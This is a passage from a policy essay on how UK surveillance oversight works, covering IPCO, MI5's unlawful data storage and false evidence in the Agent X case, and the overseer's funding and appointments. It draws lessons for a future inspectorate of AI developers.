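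Public criticism also arrives late. According to IPCO's *Annual Reports* page, the report for 2023 came out on 22 May 2025, almost 17 months after the year ended, and the report for 2024 came out on 16 December 2025. Leveson had sent the 2024 report to the Prime Minister in July, so nearly five months of the delay came after he had finished it. He can press an agency in private in the meantime. But AI developers now release new models every few months, so a public warning after 17 months might concern a model that nobody uses any more.

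### Other faults, fixed and unfixed

The Home Office runs the computer system that the police and other law enforcement agencies use to manage interception warrants and the intercepted material. The system is old, and the Home Office planned to launch a replacement in 2020. It restarted the project in 2021 and moved the target to 2025/26, with a reduced system that agencies would have to develop further themselves. In July 2024 it told IPCO that it would not deliver a central replacement. Each agency would have to find its own, and the old system would stay in use until then.

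IPCO had raised concerns throughout. Its chief executive attends the programme's board as an observer, and Leveson wrote to the responsible official expressing his disappointment. The existing system is stable, so the problem is still a risk rather than a breach, but IPCO called the lack of a coherent plan "unacceptable". An inspectorate can identify such a problem years in advance and still have no way to make a government department build software.

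Police forces have also been slow, making uneven progress over six years in managing the material they collect covertly. In 2024 IPCO inspected some of them jointly with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, and found poor training, weak policies and no internal audits of data handling. Forces did better where they had brought in senior records specialists and a senior officer took responsibility. Security was good almost everywhere, so the material was mostly safe from outsiders, even where forces had no proper system for deciding when to delete it.

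IPCO had more success with the police forces that were marking too many requests for communications data as urgent. The urgent share had reached 25% by April 2024, more than double the 2019 level, and fell to 18% by November after IPCO raised this with the forces. This problem was easier to fix because it did not need new technology, and IPCO's own staff handle these requests, so they could see every week whether the police had changed.

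In one case the government changed the rule that two intelligence agencies had broken. Inspectors found in 2023 that MI5 had arranged for some companies to hand over data voluntarily, and GCHQ interpreted the law the same way. The official code told agencies not to invite telecoms companies to disclose communications data under exemptions in data-protection law. The agencies argued that they needed no exemption, because the laws allowing such disclosures are public and customers could therefore expect their data to be disclosed. Leveson called this "wholly unrealistic", since few customers know complex legislation, and ruled that both agencies had made a relevant error.

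He also accepted that strict compliance was unworkable. So many businesses count as telecoms operators that an agency often cannot know in advance whether the rule applies. The government dropped the rule from the new code in June 2025. That may well have been sensible, but the finding changed the rule more than it changed what the agencies did. AI developers would surely also argue that the rules they had broken were unworkable, and sometimes they would be right.

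### Why a rising error count can be good news

Authorities themselves report most of the errors IPCO learns about. The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors in 2024, up from 222 the year before. MI5's total rose from 143 to 203 and GCHQ's from 59 to 116, while MI6's fell from 20 to 14.

Two categories account for 107 of the overall increase of 111 errors. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets, large collections of data mostly about people of no intelligence interest, rose from 43 to 113. MI5 had started to check more thoroughly the reasons staff record for their searches, and most of the errors were mistyped names or phone numbers. GCHQ's bulk interception and hacking errors rose from 38 to 75, which IPCO attributes to better reporting by staff and more internal reviews. IPCO saw no sign of a systemic failure in any of these errors.

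The number of errors an agency reports depends on how many it makes and what share of them it notices. An agency that makes 1,000 errors a year and notices one in ten reports 100. If it then halves its errors to 500 but notices four in ten, it reports 200, so its record looks twice as bad even though it has improved.

MI5 discovered that it still had access to a hidden camera after the authorisation for it had ended. It then reviewed its other cameras and found ten more cases in which a camera had kept taking pictures for too long or staff had been slow to cancel the authorisation. Without this review, the statistics would have shown one error instead of eleven.

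But better detection explains only part of the increase at the National Crime Agency, where errors in handling intercepted material rose from 18 in 2023 to 47 in 2024. The agency found some of them by investigating its own past work. IPCO also found poor training and staff who did not follow guidance, and errors were still coming in at the same rate at the end of the year. Leveson raised the matter with the agency's head and promised further inspections.

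Inspectors cannot tell from the count alone which explanation is right, but they could find out by checking a random sample of files for errors and seeing how many the agency had already reported. If it had reported nine out of ten, a rising count would probably mean more errors, but if it had reported only two out of ten, the count would mean very little. An AI inspectorate could run the same check on a developer's safety logs. It would be unwise to punish companies simply for reporting more incidents than their competitors, because they would soon learn to look less hard for them.

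Inspections and error reports rely on the organisation being honest. MI5 stayed silent for years about failures in how it stored data and misled courts about a neo-Nazi informant, as ABC News reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026).

### Errors in communications data

Most errors involve requests for communications data, which far outnumber warrants. Police forces, other public bodies and telecoms companies made 1,730 reportable errors in 2024, up from 1,551 in 2023 and 903 in 2018. The 2024 total equals 0.50% of the 345,567 authorisations. An error is reportable only if someone obtained data as a result, so these figures exclude the many mistakes that staff catch in time.

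IPCO breaks down all but seven of these errors by who made them. Those responsible include applicants (usually investigators), the specialist officers who pass requests to the companies, and the companies themselves.

| Type of error | Applicant | Specialist officer | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong phone number or other identifier | 405 | 226 | 95 |
| Wrong date or time | 56 | 349 | 65 |
| Too much data, or none | 0 | 0 | 194 |
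| No authority under the 2016 Act | 87 | 207 | 0 |
| Other, including system faults | 10 | 23 | 6 |
| **Total** | **558** | **805** | **360** |

Most of the mistakes are mundane, such as two digits in the wrong order, and staff usually notice them before they cause harm. Some of the recent increase comes from a 2023 change in official advice, which made clear that certain records from banking, streaming, deliveries and internet-connected cars count as communications data. Investigators used to obtain these records under data-protection law, and some continued to do so after they needed an authorisation. An AI regulator that widened its definition of an incident would see a similar increase, and would have to warn people not to read it as a decline in safety.

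An error rate of 0.50% is a poor measure of the harm done, because a wrong digit can be harmless or can send police to a stranger's home. IPCO considers matching an internet address to a person or building the most likely source of a serious error. Since 2017 police have had extra checks for this, in which a colleague reviews the work.

### When an error counts as serious

IPCO investigated nine potentially serious errors in 2024, all of them involving communications data, and decided that none met the legal test of significant prejudice or harm. In one, a helpline had given police the connection details of a caller it was worried about. A member of police staff chose the wrong time zone when requesting the records, and officers went to the wrong address. In another, an officer looking for a missing person used a phone number from a different investigation. IPCO found no sign in either case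 that the resulting delay had made things worse for the person police were trying to help.

In a third case, police investigating child grooming visited an address and questioned residents who had nothing to do with the investigation. The telecoms company had supplied a shortened internet address for technical reasons and had said so in a note attached to the data, but the police did not act on the note. IPCO decided that the visit had not caused significant prejudice or harm. This shows how high the threshold is, because some people would find it very distressing to have police at the door asking about child grooming. IPCO did not write to anyone affected by the nine errors, so its judgement of how much they had suffered went largely unchallenged.

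EconoTimes reports that four errors met the test in 2025 but does not describe the harm they caused. A rise from none to four is too small to show a trend, especially since the count depends heavily on how IPCO applies the test.

The report for 2025 describes a separate failure at GCHQ. The agency uses communications data to look for unidentified people who may be of interest. GCHQ did not know that an internet application with fairly few users worked in an unusual way that made this method unreliable. In a few cases, it linked innocent people to terrorism. Martin reports that on five occasions the authorities stopped and detained people at ports or airports, downloaded the contents of their devices and took their biometrics.

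IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and had acted to limit the effects as soon as it found out, adding that "intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong". Martin does not say whether any of these cases were among the year's four serious errors. They may not have been errors in the legal sense, because a relevant error is a failure to follow the rules, and GCHQ may have followed the rules but used a method that did not work. Yet the people at the airports seem to have suffered more than most of those in the nine cases from 2024, where somebody had clearly made a mistake.

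This gap would matter a great deal for AI, because a developer could comply with every condition of its permit and still release a model that behaved in a way nobody had predicted. If the developer only had to report breaches of the permit, it could leave the most important incidents unreported. It should have to report harmful or unexpected behaviour whether or not anyone was at fault, as some AI incident-reporting laws already require in part.

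### When the company makes the mistake

Early in 2024, police forces noticed something odd in the records a telecoms company was sending them. The effect on any single request seemed minor, but the problem affected every police force and most other law enforcement agencies to some degree. The exact cause, which took some time to find, was the way the company retrieved records from its own systems. IPCO did not name the company.

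This was not a relevant error under the 2016 Act, because only a public authority can commit one and the police had done nothing wrong. The Home Office therefore led the response. IPCO investigated far enough to satisfy itself that nobody had suffered prejudice or harm, and approved a new way of sending requests to the company that avoided the fault during repairs. Excluding companies from the definition makes sense in a law whose main purpose is to restrain the state, but it limited IPCO's role in an incident that affected more authorities than any error it could formally investigate that year.

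Companies caused 360 of the communications-data errors in 2024, or about a fifth. They reported only 39 of these directly to IPCO. The police and other authorities reported the other 321, which they may have spotted themselves or heard about from the company. IPCO passes summaries to the Information Commissioner's Office, which can take enforcement action.

Parliament has partly closed the gap. Under an amendment that took effect in October 2024, telecoms companies must tell IPCO about personal data breaches connected with interception, hacking and communications data. If a breach is serious and disclosure is in the public interest, the person affected can now be told about it and seek a remedy from the company through the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. But data-protection law generally treats a personal data breach as a failure of security that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure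 of data. A system that retrieves the wrong records might not qualify, so the 2024 fault could fall outside the new duty too.

The law reaches some companies through the public authority that hires them. The housing ministry paid contractors to gather information about building owners who were failing to replace unsafe cladding. The contractors used intermediaries, who spoke to 17 people across two projects and gave a false reason for their questions. The ministry had no legal procedure for using covert sources. IPCO treated both projects as the ministry's errors because the ministry had commissioned the work. The ministry knew so little about what had happened that IPCO had to ask the contractors for their records.

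An AI law would have to name developers directly, because a developer training its own model is not working for any public authority. The law would also have to name the contractors that test the developer's models and the cloud companies that run them, and let inspectors see the records of all three.

Errors would still be harder to find in frontier AI than in surveillance. The police receive the records a telecoms company sends, so they may notice when something is wrong. Customers might likewise notice errors in a released model. But no outsider receives anything during a training run, or when a company uses a model only internally, so inspectors would have to search the company's own logs for mistakes it had missed or decided not to report.

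## How MI5 misled judges and inspectors

A judge who reviews a warrant usually knows only what the agency has put in its application. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, misled its overseers for years in two cases. In one, it did not tell them that it was storing intercepted data unlawfully. In the other, it falsely denied having told a journalist that a violent neo-Nazi was its informant.

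### Unlawful data storage

Every interception warrant relies on safeguards that require the agency to limit how many people see the material and how many copies they make, and to destroy every copy once it has no legal grounds for keeping it. MI5 kept such material in a computer system that public documents call only the "technology environment". According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's 2023 judgment in *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service*, a case brought by two campaign groups, MI5 gave the system interim approval in 2010 without policies for how staff should use and manage it.

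In November 2014 an MI5 minute recorded that the agency was keeping a vast amount of data it did not need and was not applying its deletion rules to much of it. Eight days later, the commissioner who then oversaw interception inspected MI5 and concluded that it was complying well. The Tribunal dates the serious failings from about this time. It found that MI5 had answered the commissioner's questions properly, because it did not yet know how bad the problem was.

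By January 2016 MI5 staff were warning of data in "ungoverned spaces", and an undated paper likened much of the system to the "wild west". In March 2017 staff wrote that MI5 could not assure outsiders that it was handling information lawfully. MI5 has since accepted that it should have told its overseer about the problems in 2016. It briefed Fulford, the first Investigatory Powers Commissioner, on 27 February 2019.

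The Home Office had some warning. In December 2016 officials told the Home Secretary that MI5's risk register showed a "red" risk that it was not complying with the law on handling information, and in March 2017 they called the risk very high. MI5 did not volunteer which rules or systems it was worried about, and the officials did not press for details. The official in charge later testified that he had taken the entry to mean MI5 might break the law in future. The Tribunal found this hard to understand, since MI5 itself had described the risk as long-standing. It quoted a Canadian judge who had criticised Canada's intelligence service for also treating illegal activity as a risk. Once managers label an illegal activity this way, they can weigh it against the benefits and decide to accept it. An AI developer could likewise record a breach of its permit as an amber risk.

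In October 2018 staff told MI5's board that the system was not handling data as the law required. A board paper warned that the Commissioner might refuse further warrants until MI5 fixed this. The same month, MI5 told the Home Office that it no longer needed to brief the Commissioner because the risk had improved from red to amber. In December MI5's information policy director advised the board to tell IPCO as soon as possible, since IPCO would see silence as a serious breach of trust if it found out itself. A board committee agreed on 24 January 2019. A week later the deputy director general wrote to Fulford that the new Act had helped strengthen MI5's culture of legal compliance, but still did not tell him about the problem.

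MI5 eventually reported itself, at least partly because it feared that IPCO or the Tribunal would find out. But the double lock may also have encouraged the delay, because MI5 risked losing warrants by confessing.

The double lock began to cover MI5's interception and hacking warrants on 31 May 2018. For about nine months after that, judges approved the warrants relying on assurances that MI5 would keep the material safely and only for as long as necessary. Fulford's ruling, quoted at length in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2019* (2020), said that judges had approved warrants on "an incomplete understanding of the true factual position". He was concerned that MI5 had not briefed them fully on the subject even during their induction. The problem predated the double lock, as ministers alone had issued the warrants for the three and a half years before it, but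 judicial approval did not uncover it.

### What Fulford required

IPCO's inspectors spent five days at MI5 from 18 March 2019, with help from the Technology Advisory Panel. MI5 had just written to Fulford that it had not sufficiently understood the problem until late 2018. The inspectors read MI5's internal documents and concluded that it had a clear view of some of the legal risks by January 2018, if not earlier. The Tribunal thought Fulford clearly regarded MI5's letter as "economical with the truth".

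On 5 April Fulford ruled that MI5 had undoubtedly held data unlawfully. He nevertheless approved a number of new warrants, because MI5 had already dealt with the most urgent faults. He attached conditions for the future:

- MI5 had to carry out all its proposed repairs as quickly as it reasonably could.
- Both MI5 and IPCO had to be able to check in detail that staff were following the law.
- IPCO needed continuing reassurance that MI5 was handling new material lawfully. Without it, judges would probably refuse later warrants for data held in the system.

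IPCO inspected again in April, June and September, spending 48 days at MI5 across the four inspections. In May MI5 also disclosed faults in a second system, where it had known of some risk since 2016. IPCO judged these faults to be smaller in scale. By October IPCO was satisfied that MI5 was protecting warranted data in the first system adequately, although some safeguards relied on staff following manual procedures because MI5 could not change the technology. MI5 had barely begun deleting the old data.

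IPCO got this fixed much faster than it has managed with GCHQ's lost storage devices. Fulford could credibly threaten to withhold warrants because the fault lay in the arrangements that a warrant depends on, and because MI5 knew he was reading its applications. The power to approve warrants gave the inspectors leverage, even though it had not helped the judges find the problem.

IPCO also began checking data storage at every authority it oversees. It started by asking police forces to assess themselves, including whether they knew of any systems that lacked safeguards, and planned visits where the answers revealed serious weaknesses. This was a sensible way to cover hundreds of organisations, but an organisation that did not understand its own computers could honestly say it knew of no such systems even if it had them.

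### What the Tribunal decided

In January 2023 the Tribunal ruled that MI5 had obtained unlawful warrants between late 2014 and 5 April 2019. It found that the Home Secretary had acted irrationally by not asking how serious the reported problems were. It also held that the strict candour rules for police search warrants apply to MI5, which the government had disputed, partly because the targets of surveillance may never learn of it and so cannot correct the record. When an agency asks for a warrant, it must tell the minister about serious and long-standing breaches, though it need not report every small one.

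MI5 had also breached its duty of candour to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in an earlier case about bulk data. According to the Tribunal, Privacy International applied to reopen that case in February 2023.

The Tribunal declared no individual to blame and awarded no compensation. It also refused to cancel the warrants or make MI5 destroy everything it had kept unlawfully, because it thought doing so would badly damage national security. Nobody could reliably work out which warrants were affected, and MI5 had kept only a small proportion of the material for too long. There was no evidence that anyone had been harmed.

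Whether MI5 set out to deceive anyone is still disputed. Sir Martin Donnelly, a former senior civil servant who reviewed the affair for the Home Secretary, concluded that MI5 had not tried to hide information but had shared too little to show how urgent the problem was. The Tribunal also had no evidence of deliberate concealment, but called MI5's silence a serious misjudgement. Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023) was harsher, saying that MI5 had disregarded the law "at its highest levels".

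The campaign groups also argued that the oversight system was inadequate because it relied on MI5 to assess its own systems and report its own faults. The Tribunal rejected this, saying that MI5 had broken its duty to report and that Fulford's vigorous response proved the safeguards worked. His response is good evidence that IPCO would act on a problem it knew about, but not that it could find one MI5 had failed to report. Fulford acted within weeks of being told, but nobody outside MI5 had understood the problem in the preceding four years.

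### Agent X

The man known as X informed on extremist networks for MI5. In 2020 a BBC journalist, Daniel De Simone, was preparing a story about X's own extremism. In calls to De Simone, a senior MI5 officer tried to stop the story by telling him that X was an agent, although MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that anyone works for it. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* describes the calls. The BBC later found that X had abused two former partners and used his work for MI5 to terrorise one of them, known publicly as Beth.

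In January 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying X. A senior officer, Witness A, told the court that MI5 had kept to its policy throughout its dealings with De Simone, which was false. The High Court later noted that MI5 had repeated the claim in answer to questions from the special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent the excluded side's interests in secret hearings. The court allowed the BBC to report the allegations without naming X.

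MI5 told IPCO about the BBC's interest that same month. IPCO's inspectors, who had never looked at X's case before, reviewed it in May 2022, around the time the BBC broadcast its story, and inspected it in detail in August. IPCO (2025) says they found that MI5 had broken several rules on managing X and on protecting him and the people his work affected. MI5's records were seriously inadequate. The inspectors also concluded, correctly, that MI5 had told the BBC that X was an agent.

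MI5 got IPCO to drop this last finding by giving it two wrong assurances. After IPCO sent it a draft report in February 2023 to check for factual errors, MI5 insisted that it had not departed from its policy. At a meeting in April, IPCO officials asked for documents to support this, and Leveson, by then the Commissioner, asked again in writing in December. MI5 repeated its assurance. It could not produce any records from the time, but sent copies of the evidence it had given the High Court.

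That evidence seemed to confirm what MI5 was telling IPCO because it contained the same false account in another form. IPCO removed its finding and sent the final report to MI5 in March 2024.

The BBC identified three false statements in the final report: that MI5 had planned not to reveal X's role, that MI5 had no policy of recording all such conversations with journalists, and that De Simone's witness statement confirmed there had been no disclosure. IPCO blamed the first two on MI5's assurances but accepted that the third was its own interpretation. IPCO might have settled the matter by asking De Simone directly, although inspectors of secret work are understandably reluctant to discuss it with journalists.

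IPCO argues that the disclosure did not matter much for its own purposes, because MI5 should have kept a clear record of such an important decision whether or not it had told De Simone. The final report criticised MI5's record-keeping more strongly than the draft did. This defence is reasonable but incomplete, because the draft had contradicted MI5's evidence to the courts and the final version no longer did.

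### How the false account collapsed

The BBC challenged MI5's evidence in late 2024. It had recordings, according to Enikos' *Σκάνδαλο στην MI5* (2026), a Greek news report. MI5 apologised to the High Court and, after an internal review, blamed mistakes, poor memories and bad records. According to the BBC, MI5's barrister told the court in June 2025 that the officer who had called De Simone had answered 15 hours of questions and that there was "no intent" to mislead.

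Two senior officers gave the court new statements about what had gone wrong, but neither mentioned IPCO's reports, even in the secret part of the case. Mr Justice Chamberlain learned of the reports only after he made MI5 hand over another secret document that referred to them. So the litigation revealed that MI5 had misled its inspectors as well.

On 2 July 2025, three judges, including the Lady Chief Justice, gave judgment in the High Court's *HM Attorney General v BBC* (2025), which concerned false evidence in two cases, the BBC injunction and Beth's claim against MI5. The judges concluded that MI5 had misled the High Court, the Tribunal, the Commissioner and the special advocates, according to the ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025). They also found serious procedural faults in the investigations that followed and called for a new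 one, preferably led by the Commissioner.

The Tribunal agreed on 30 July. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025) wrote to Leveson, asking him to look into how MI5 had answered IPCO's own queries as well as Beth's claim. On 16 September, the Prime Minister formally directed IPCO to investigate, and Leveson's deputy, Sir John Goldring, led the work.

Leveson published the open version of Goldring's report on 16 July 2026. The officer who told De Simone about X knew throughout that he had done so but failed to report it, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). Others at MI5 also knew, but MI5 missed several chances to correct the false account. The file on X contained evidence that should have prompted more questions.

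Goldring found that MI5 officers had breached their duty of candour. MI5's lawyers had assumed that the people who supplied facts for its witness statements understood this duty, and had not explained it to them. These "corporate" statements draw on several people's knowledge, so the witness who signs one may believe something that a colleague knows is false. AI companies would probably use similar statements to describe their safety tests. A regulator could require the staff who ran each test to confirm the part of the statement that describes it.

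MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, has set up a major programme to deal with the failings, and IPCO will monitor it. MI5 had already changed how it manages informants after the 2022 inspection, and IPCO has checked those changes at later inspections. The High Court also gave specific guidance on how agencies like MI5 should present evidence in future, as UK Human Rights Blog's *False evidence, procedurally deficient investigation, and warning bells for contempt* (2025) notes. Candour is harder to inspect than record-keeping, but IPCO could test it by comparing a sample of MI5's formal statements with the files behind them.

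MI5 settled Beth's legal claim for a substantial sum in March 2026, and McCallum apologised for how the agency had handled her case. The Centre for Women's Justice says in *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings’ by MI5* that nobody has prosecuted X for the abuse. Enikos mentions resignations and disciplinary proceedings at MI5.

On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided not to begin contempt proceedings against MI5, McCallum or any individual officer, saying that proceedings would not be in the public interest. Police can still give prosecutors evidence of other offences, such as perverting the course of justice, according to The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026).

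In *Spies and judges*, a column for Prospect magazine, Green sets out the court's reasons and criticises several of them. The court said that a fine would take money from fighting terrorism, that it was not well placed to test the evidence, and that MI5 might have no legal identity of its own to hold in contempt. Green replies that courts fine water companies and charities even though the money has better uses, that testing evidence is the courts' job, and that the director general could answer for MI5 as chief constables do for their forces. He accepts that the judges could not simply adopt Goldring's findings, some of which are disputed.

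An AI developer would be easier to punish than MI5, because a company has a legal identity and usually has shareholders to bear a fine. But a government that relied on the company's models for defence might well argue that punishing it would be against the public interest.

### Two locks and one source of facts

If the minister and the judge read the same application, an omission by the agency can mislead both. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 applications have a serious fault, and that the fault is visible in the papers in only 60 of them. The minister spots half of the 60 visible faults, and the judge spots half of the remaining 30. The judge's review therefore reduces the number of faulty approvals from 70 to 55. But in 40 of those 55, the fault doesn't appear in the papers, so a third or fourth reviewer reading the same papers would miss it too. American judges have also approved surveillance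 applications with serious omissions.

The data-storage case comes close to this, except that the Home Office had received vague warnings that were not in the warrant applications. A judge who had seen the red entries in the risk register might have asked the questions that officials did not. The second lock would therefore be more useful if the judge could see the first decision-maker's other dealings with the applicant. For AI, these would include the regulator's inspection reports, its correspondence with the developer and any complaints from staff.

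The Agent X case tests inspectors and courts more than the double lock, because MI5 authorises its own informants without approval from a minister or judge. Together, the two cases show several ways the truth can come out.

| What overseers did not know | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| MI5 was storing data unlawfully | MI5 reported itself, about three years late |
| MI5 had understood the problem earlier than it said | IPCO inspectors read its internal documents |
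| MI5 had managed X badly and kept poor records | IPCO inspectors examined the case after MI5 told them of the BBC's interest |
| MI5 had told a journalist that X was an agent | IPCO inspectors found this but withdrew it, and the BBC later exposed it |
| MI5 had misled IPCO about X | A judge ordered MI5 to disclose a secret document |

No minister or judge discovered any of this while considering a warrant. But this record is a little unfair to them, because a judge who catches a misleading application will usually deal with it out of public view.

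The inspectors did better by using MI5's own documents. An agency writes an application to persuade a judge, but it writes most of its internal papers for its own use, often before anyone has thought of a cover story. Inspectors who read those papers therefore have an advantage over a judge who reads a summary.

Inspectors also have to choose the right files. IPCO said in its report for 2019 that reviewing all the paperwork on informants would not be proportionate, partly because it would reveal the true identities of all current and former agents to inspectors. IPCO also saw no need to read every internal note, given the high standards it had found. It might never have examined X's case if a journalist had not taken an interest.

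A correct finding is of limited use if the inspected organisation can talk the inspectors out of it. IPCO could have kept its conclusion about X in the final report and recorded MI5's objection beside it. An AI inspectorate should probably do this as a rule, and withdraw a finding only when a developer produces documents from the time that disprove it.

De Simone could expose the false account because he had been on the other end of the phone. Few surveillance operations have an outside witness like that, but AI development has more. The cloud company that rents out the chips knows how much computing a training run has used. Outside testers have their own results and can say whether a developer has reported them fairly. If the judge received this information directly from the cloud company and the testers, the developer would no longer control all the facts on which both locks depend.

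## Who funds, appoints and vets the overseer

IPCO dropped its correct finding about Agent X because it believed MI5's assurances over its own inspectors. An overseer can make that mistake honestly, but repeated mistakes of this kind would suggest capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith, because an inspector who has spent ten years visiting an agency may sincerely think it is nearly always right.

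An overseer can lose its independence in at least five ways. Whoever funds it can underfund it, and whoever appoints its leaders can choose lenient ones or decline to renew difficult ones. Staff who move between the overseer and the body it inspects, or hope to, may avoid making enemies. An overseer that gets all its information from that body will tend to see what the body wants it to see. People who work on the same secret problems for years can also come to share an outlook without anyone intending it.

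### Money

IPCO depends on funding from a department whose conduct it has to judge. The Home Secretary sets IPCO's budget and also issues warrants, and two parts of the Home Office, Border Force and Immigration Enforcement, use powers that IPCO inspects.

The law offers some protection. The minister must consult the Commissioner and provide the staff, buildings and equipment the judges need for their work. But the duty covers only what the minister "considers necessary", and the Treasury must approve the number of staff.

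The Home Secretary allocated IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the previous year's £15.9 million. IPCO had spent only £15.3 million that year, so the cut roughly matched the money it had not used. The longer-term pressure on its budget looks more serious. Pay makes up about 72% of IPCO's spending, and its pay budget has not changed since 2017, although consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter. Over the same period, IPCO took on eight new areas of work without extra funding, including checking how GCHQ decides whether to disclose the software flaws it discovers.

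Warrant applications stayed fairly steady from 2022 to 2024, but requests to keep police officers undercover for more than a year rose from about six a month in 2023 to over ten in 2024. Each of these requests needs an inspection and a report as well as a judge's decision. IPCO has coped by using fewer judges, inspecting more often by video or on paper, and buying software to process warrants faster. The latest cut will delay one of its software projects and the savings that project was supposed to produce.

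In July 2025 IPCO said it had already made every saving it could without significantly changing how it operates. Further cuts would probably make inspections less frequent or shallower, which IPCO said would reduce the quality of oversight. They could also slow decisions on communications data, which would delay police investigations and harm victims of crime.

A shortage of money is likely to weaken inspection before it weakens approval, even if nobody plans it that way. If approvals slowed, the police would complain to the Home Office at once. Few people would notice if inspectors came every two years instead of every year, and the inspected agency would have the least reason to object. Sir Stanley Burnton, the last Interception of Communications Commissioner, urged the government to fund IPCO properly, partly so that it would not become a bottleneck for important investigations. That reason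 supports funding for approvals much more than for inspections.

IPCO has criticised the Home Office even though the department funds it. It attacked the department's failed software project, raised "strong concerns" that part of a draft official code misstated the law on financial records, and objected when the Home Office encouraged public bodies to follow draft codes before the consultation on them had finished. In his report for 2024, Leveson reminded the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, that she had said in opposition that strong powers need strong oversight. He also acknowledged the pressure on public finances. IPCO has published nothing to suggest that the Home Office cut IPCO's budget as a punishment.

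### What happened to Parliament's committee

The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers who scrutinise the intelligence agencies for Parliament, has fared much worse. The Cabinet Office controls the committee's staff and money, even though the committee oversees substantial parts of the Cabinet Office. The committee's *Press Notice* (2025) describes what followed.

From 2013 the committee's office was supposed to have about 15 staff and £1.84 million a year. The Cabinet Office cut this to nine staff and £1.425 million for 2024/25, a 23% reduction in funding. Meanwhile, the organisations the committee oversees were spending £3 billion a year more than in 2014. Staff were hard to recruit and keep, and the office shrank to its smallest size in over 20 years. Shortly before the 2024 election the Deputy Prime Minister agreed to 15 extra posts, but officials did not act on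 this before Parliament dissolved. The committee then ceased to exist for more than six months. The committee says these problems and an outdated remit left it at times unable to perform its legal functions.

The committee could still criticise the government. It published a report on China and secured changes to the 2024 surveillance law, including tighter limits on which public bodies can demand communications data. Cutting its staff reduced how much it could investigate but did not change its opinions. The committee has since begun recruiting the extra staff, and in July 2025 it had its first meeting with a Prime Minister in more than a decade.

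IPCO may have escaped cuts on this scale because the agencies need a judge's approval before most warrants can take effect, whereas they can carry on working when a parliamentary committee is not sitting. If so, this is a reason to give an AI inspectorate some part in approving permits, since developers would then want it to have enough staff.

### Appointments and what the public may read

The Prime Minister appoints the Judicial Commissioners, but under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* can appoint only people recommended by the Lord Chancellor and by the heads of the judiciary in England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner must also recommend the other commissioners. The Prime Minister therefore cannot appoint anyone the judges reject. The government can still block a candidate at two points, because the Lord Chancellor, who is a government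 minister, can withhold a recommendation and the Prime Minister can refuse to make the appointment.

Removing a commissioner mid-term requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament, unless the commissioner has gone bankrupt, received a prison sentence or been disqualified from running a company. But a term lasts only three years, and reappointment requires the agreement of the same people who agreed to the first appointment, including the Prime Minister, whose ministers know how often the commissioner has refused them.

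Renewal seems to be routine. IPCO's *Judicial Commissioners reappointed* names six judges whom the Prime Minister reappointed for another three years, and IPCO (2025) lists three more reappointments and two new appointments. These reappointments are weak evidence of independence, because such announcements would probably not mention a judge who wanted to stay but was not reappointed.

The judges' position outside IPCO is more reassuring, because they depend less on being renewed. Fulford remained a Court of Appeal judge when he became the first Commissioner, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Appeal judge appointed as first Investigatory Powers Commissioner*. If the government had declined to renew him, he would have kept a job from which ministers could not dismiss him. Retired judges have pensions and usually no further career to protect. A 40-year-old engineer deciding on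 AI permits would be much more exposed to pressure, since the next job might well be with a developer. A single term of seven years or so would remove the worry about renewal, although the permit body would lose experienced people sooner.

The Prime Minister also decides, after consulting IPCO, how much of its annual report to publish. The grounds for withholding material include national security and harm to the work of the authorities IPCO oversees. The second ground is broad enough to cover much material that would embarrass those authorities. Leveson did not need to send the Prime Minister a separate secret letter with the report for 2024, because he could cover everything in the report itself.

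The publication dates do not suggest that ministers delay reports to blunt criticism. The report that disclosed that thousands of GCHQ devices were missing came out ten months after the end of the year it covered, a shorter gap than for any earlier report. The report for 2023 took the longest, and IPCO itself apologised for that delay.

Outsiders have also lost a way to check on IPCO. Since a recent change in the law, freedom-of-information requests no longer cover information from or relating to IPCO, even when another public body holds it. Leveson says he still intends to be as open as he can, but IPCO's openness now depends largely on him and his successors.

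### The candidate MI5 had doubts about

In November 2017 IPCO offered Eric Kind the post of Head of Investigations, in which he would have led its investigations of the intelligence agencies. Kind had spent five years as deputy director of Privacy International, the campaign group that later helped expose MI5's data storage failures in court. Fulford had met him and invited him to apply. The official review that led to IPCO's creation had recommended hiring from campaign groups as well as the intelligence world.

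The job required developed vetting, the highest level of security clearance, and a Home Office unit decided whether to grant it. The High Court's *Kind, R (On the Application Of) v Secretary of State* (2021) describes the vetting. Kind disclosed that he had worked with WikiLeaks between about 2011 and 2013 and had visited its founder, Julian Assange, but said he had since cut ties. He had also helped journalists analyse Snowden's documents. A vetting officer interviewed him for four hours in June 2018 and recommended clearance. The officer noted that Kind could look like a perfect insider threat, but that IPCO wanted him because of his background in civil liberties.

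In September MI5 wrote to the vetting officials expressing "strong reservations" about Kind. It feared that he might be seeking secrets in order to disclose them, and that his continuing friendships made accidental leaks more likely. It also considered him "insufficiently deferential to the sanctity of confidentiality" and to the authority of those who protect it. Six days later the Home Office refused him clearance.

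MI5 had not told the Home Office to refuse Kind clearance. Its letter listed five subjects that officials could explore if they interviewed him again, mostly about whether he now thought his past conduct was wrong. The Home Office did not interview him again or tell him what the subjects were. After Fulford's office became involved, the Home Office promised to review the whole case, but its officials had already written a paper recommending another refusal. They rejected granting clearance at IPCO's own risk, partly because it might seem to undermine their relationship with MI5. In the same paper, they acknowledged that it was awkward to rely on information from an agency that IPCO oversaw.

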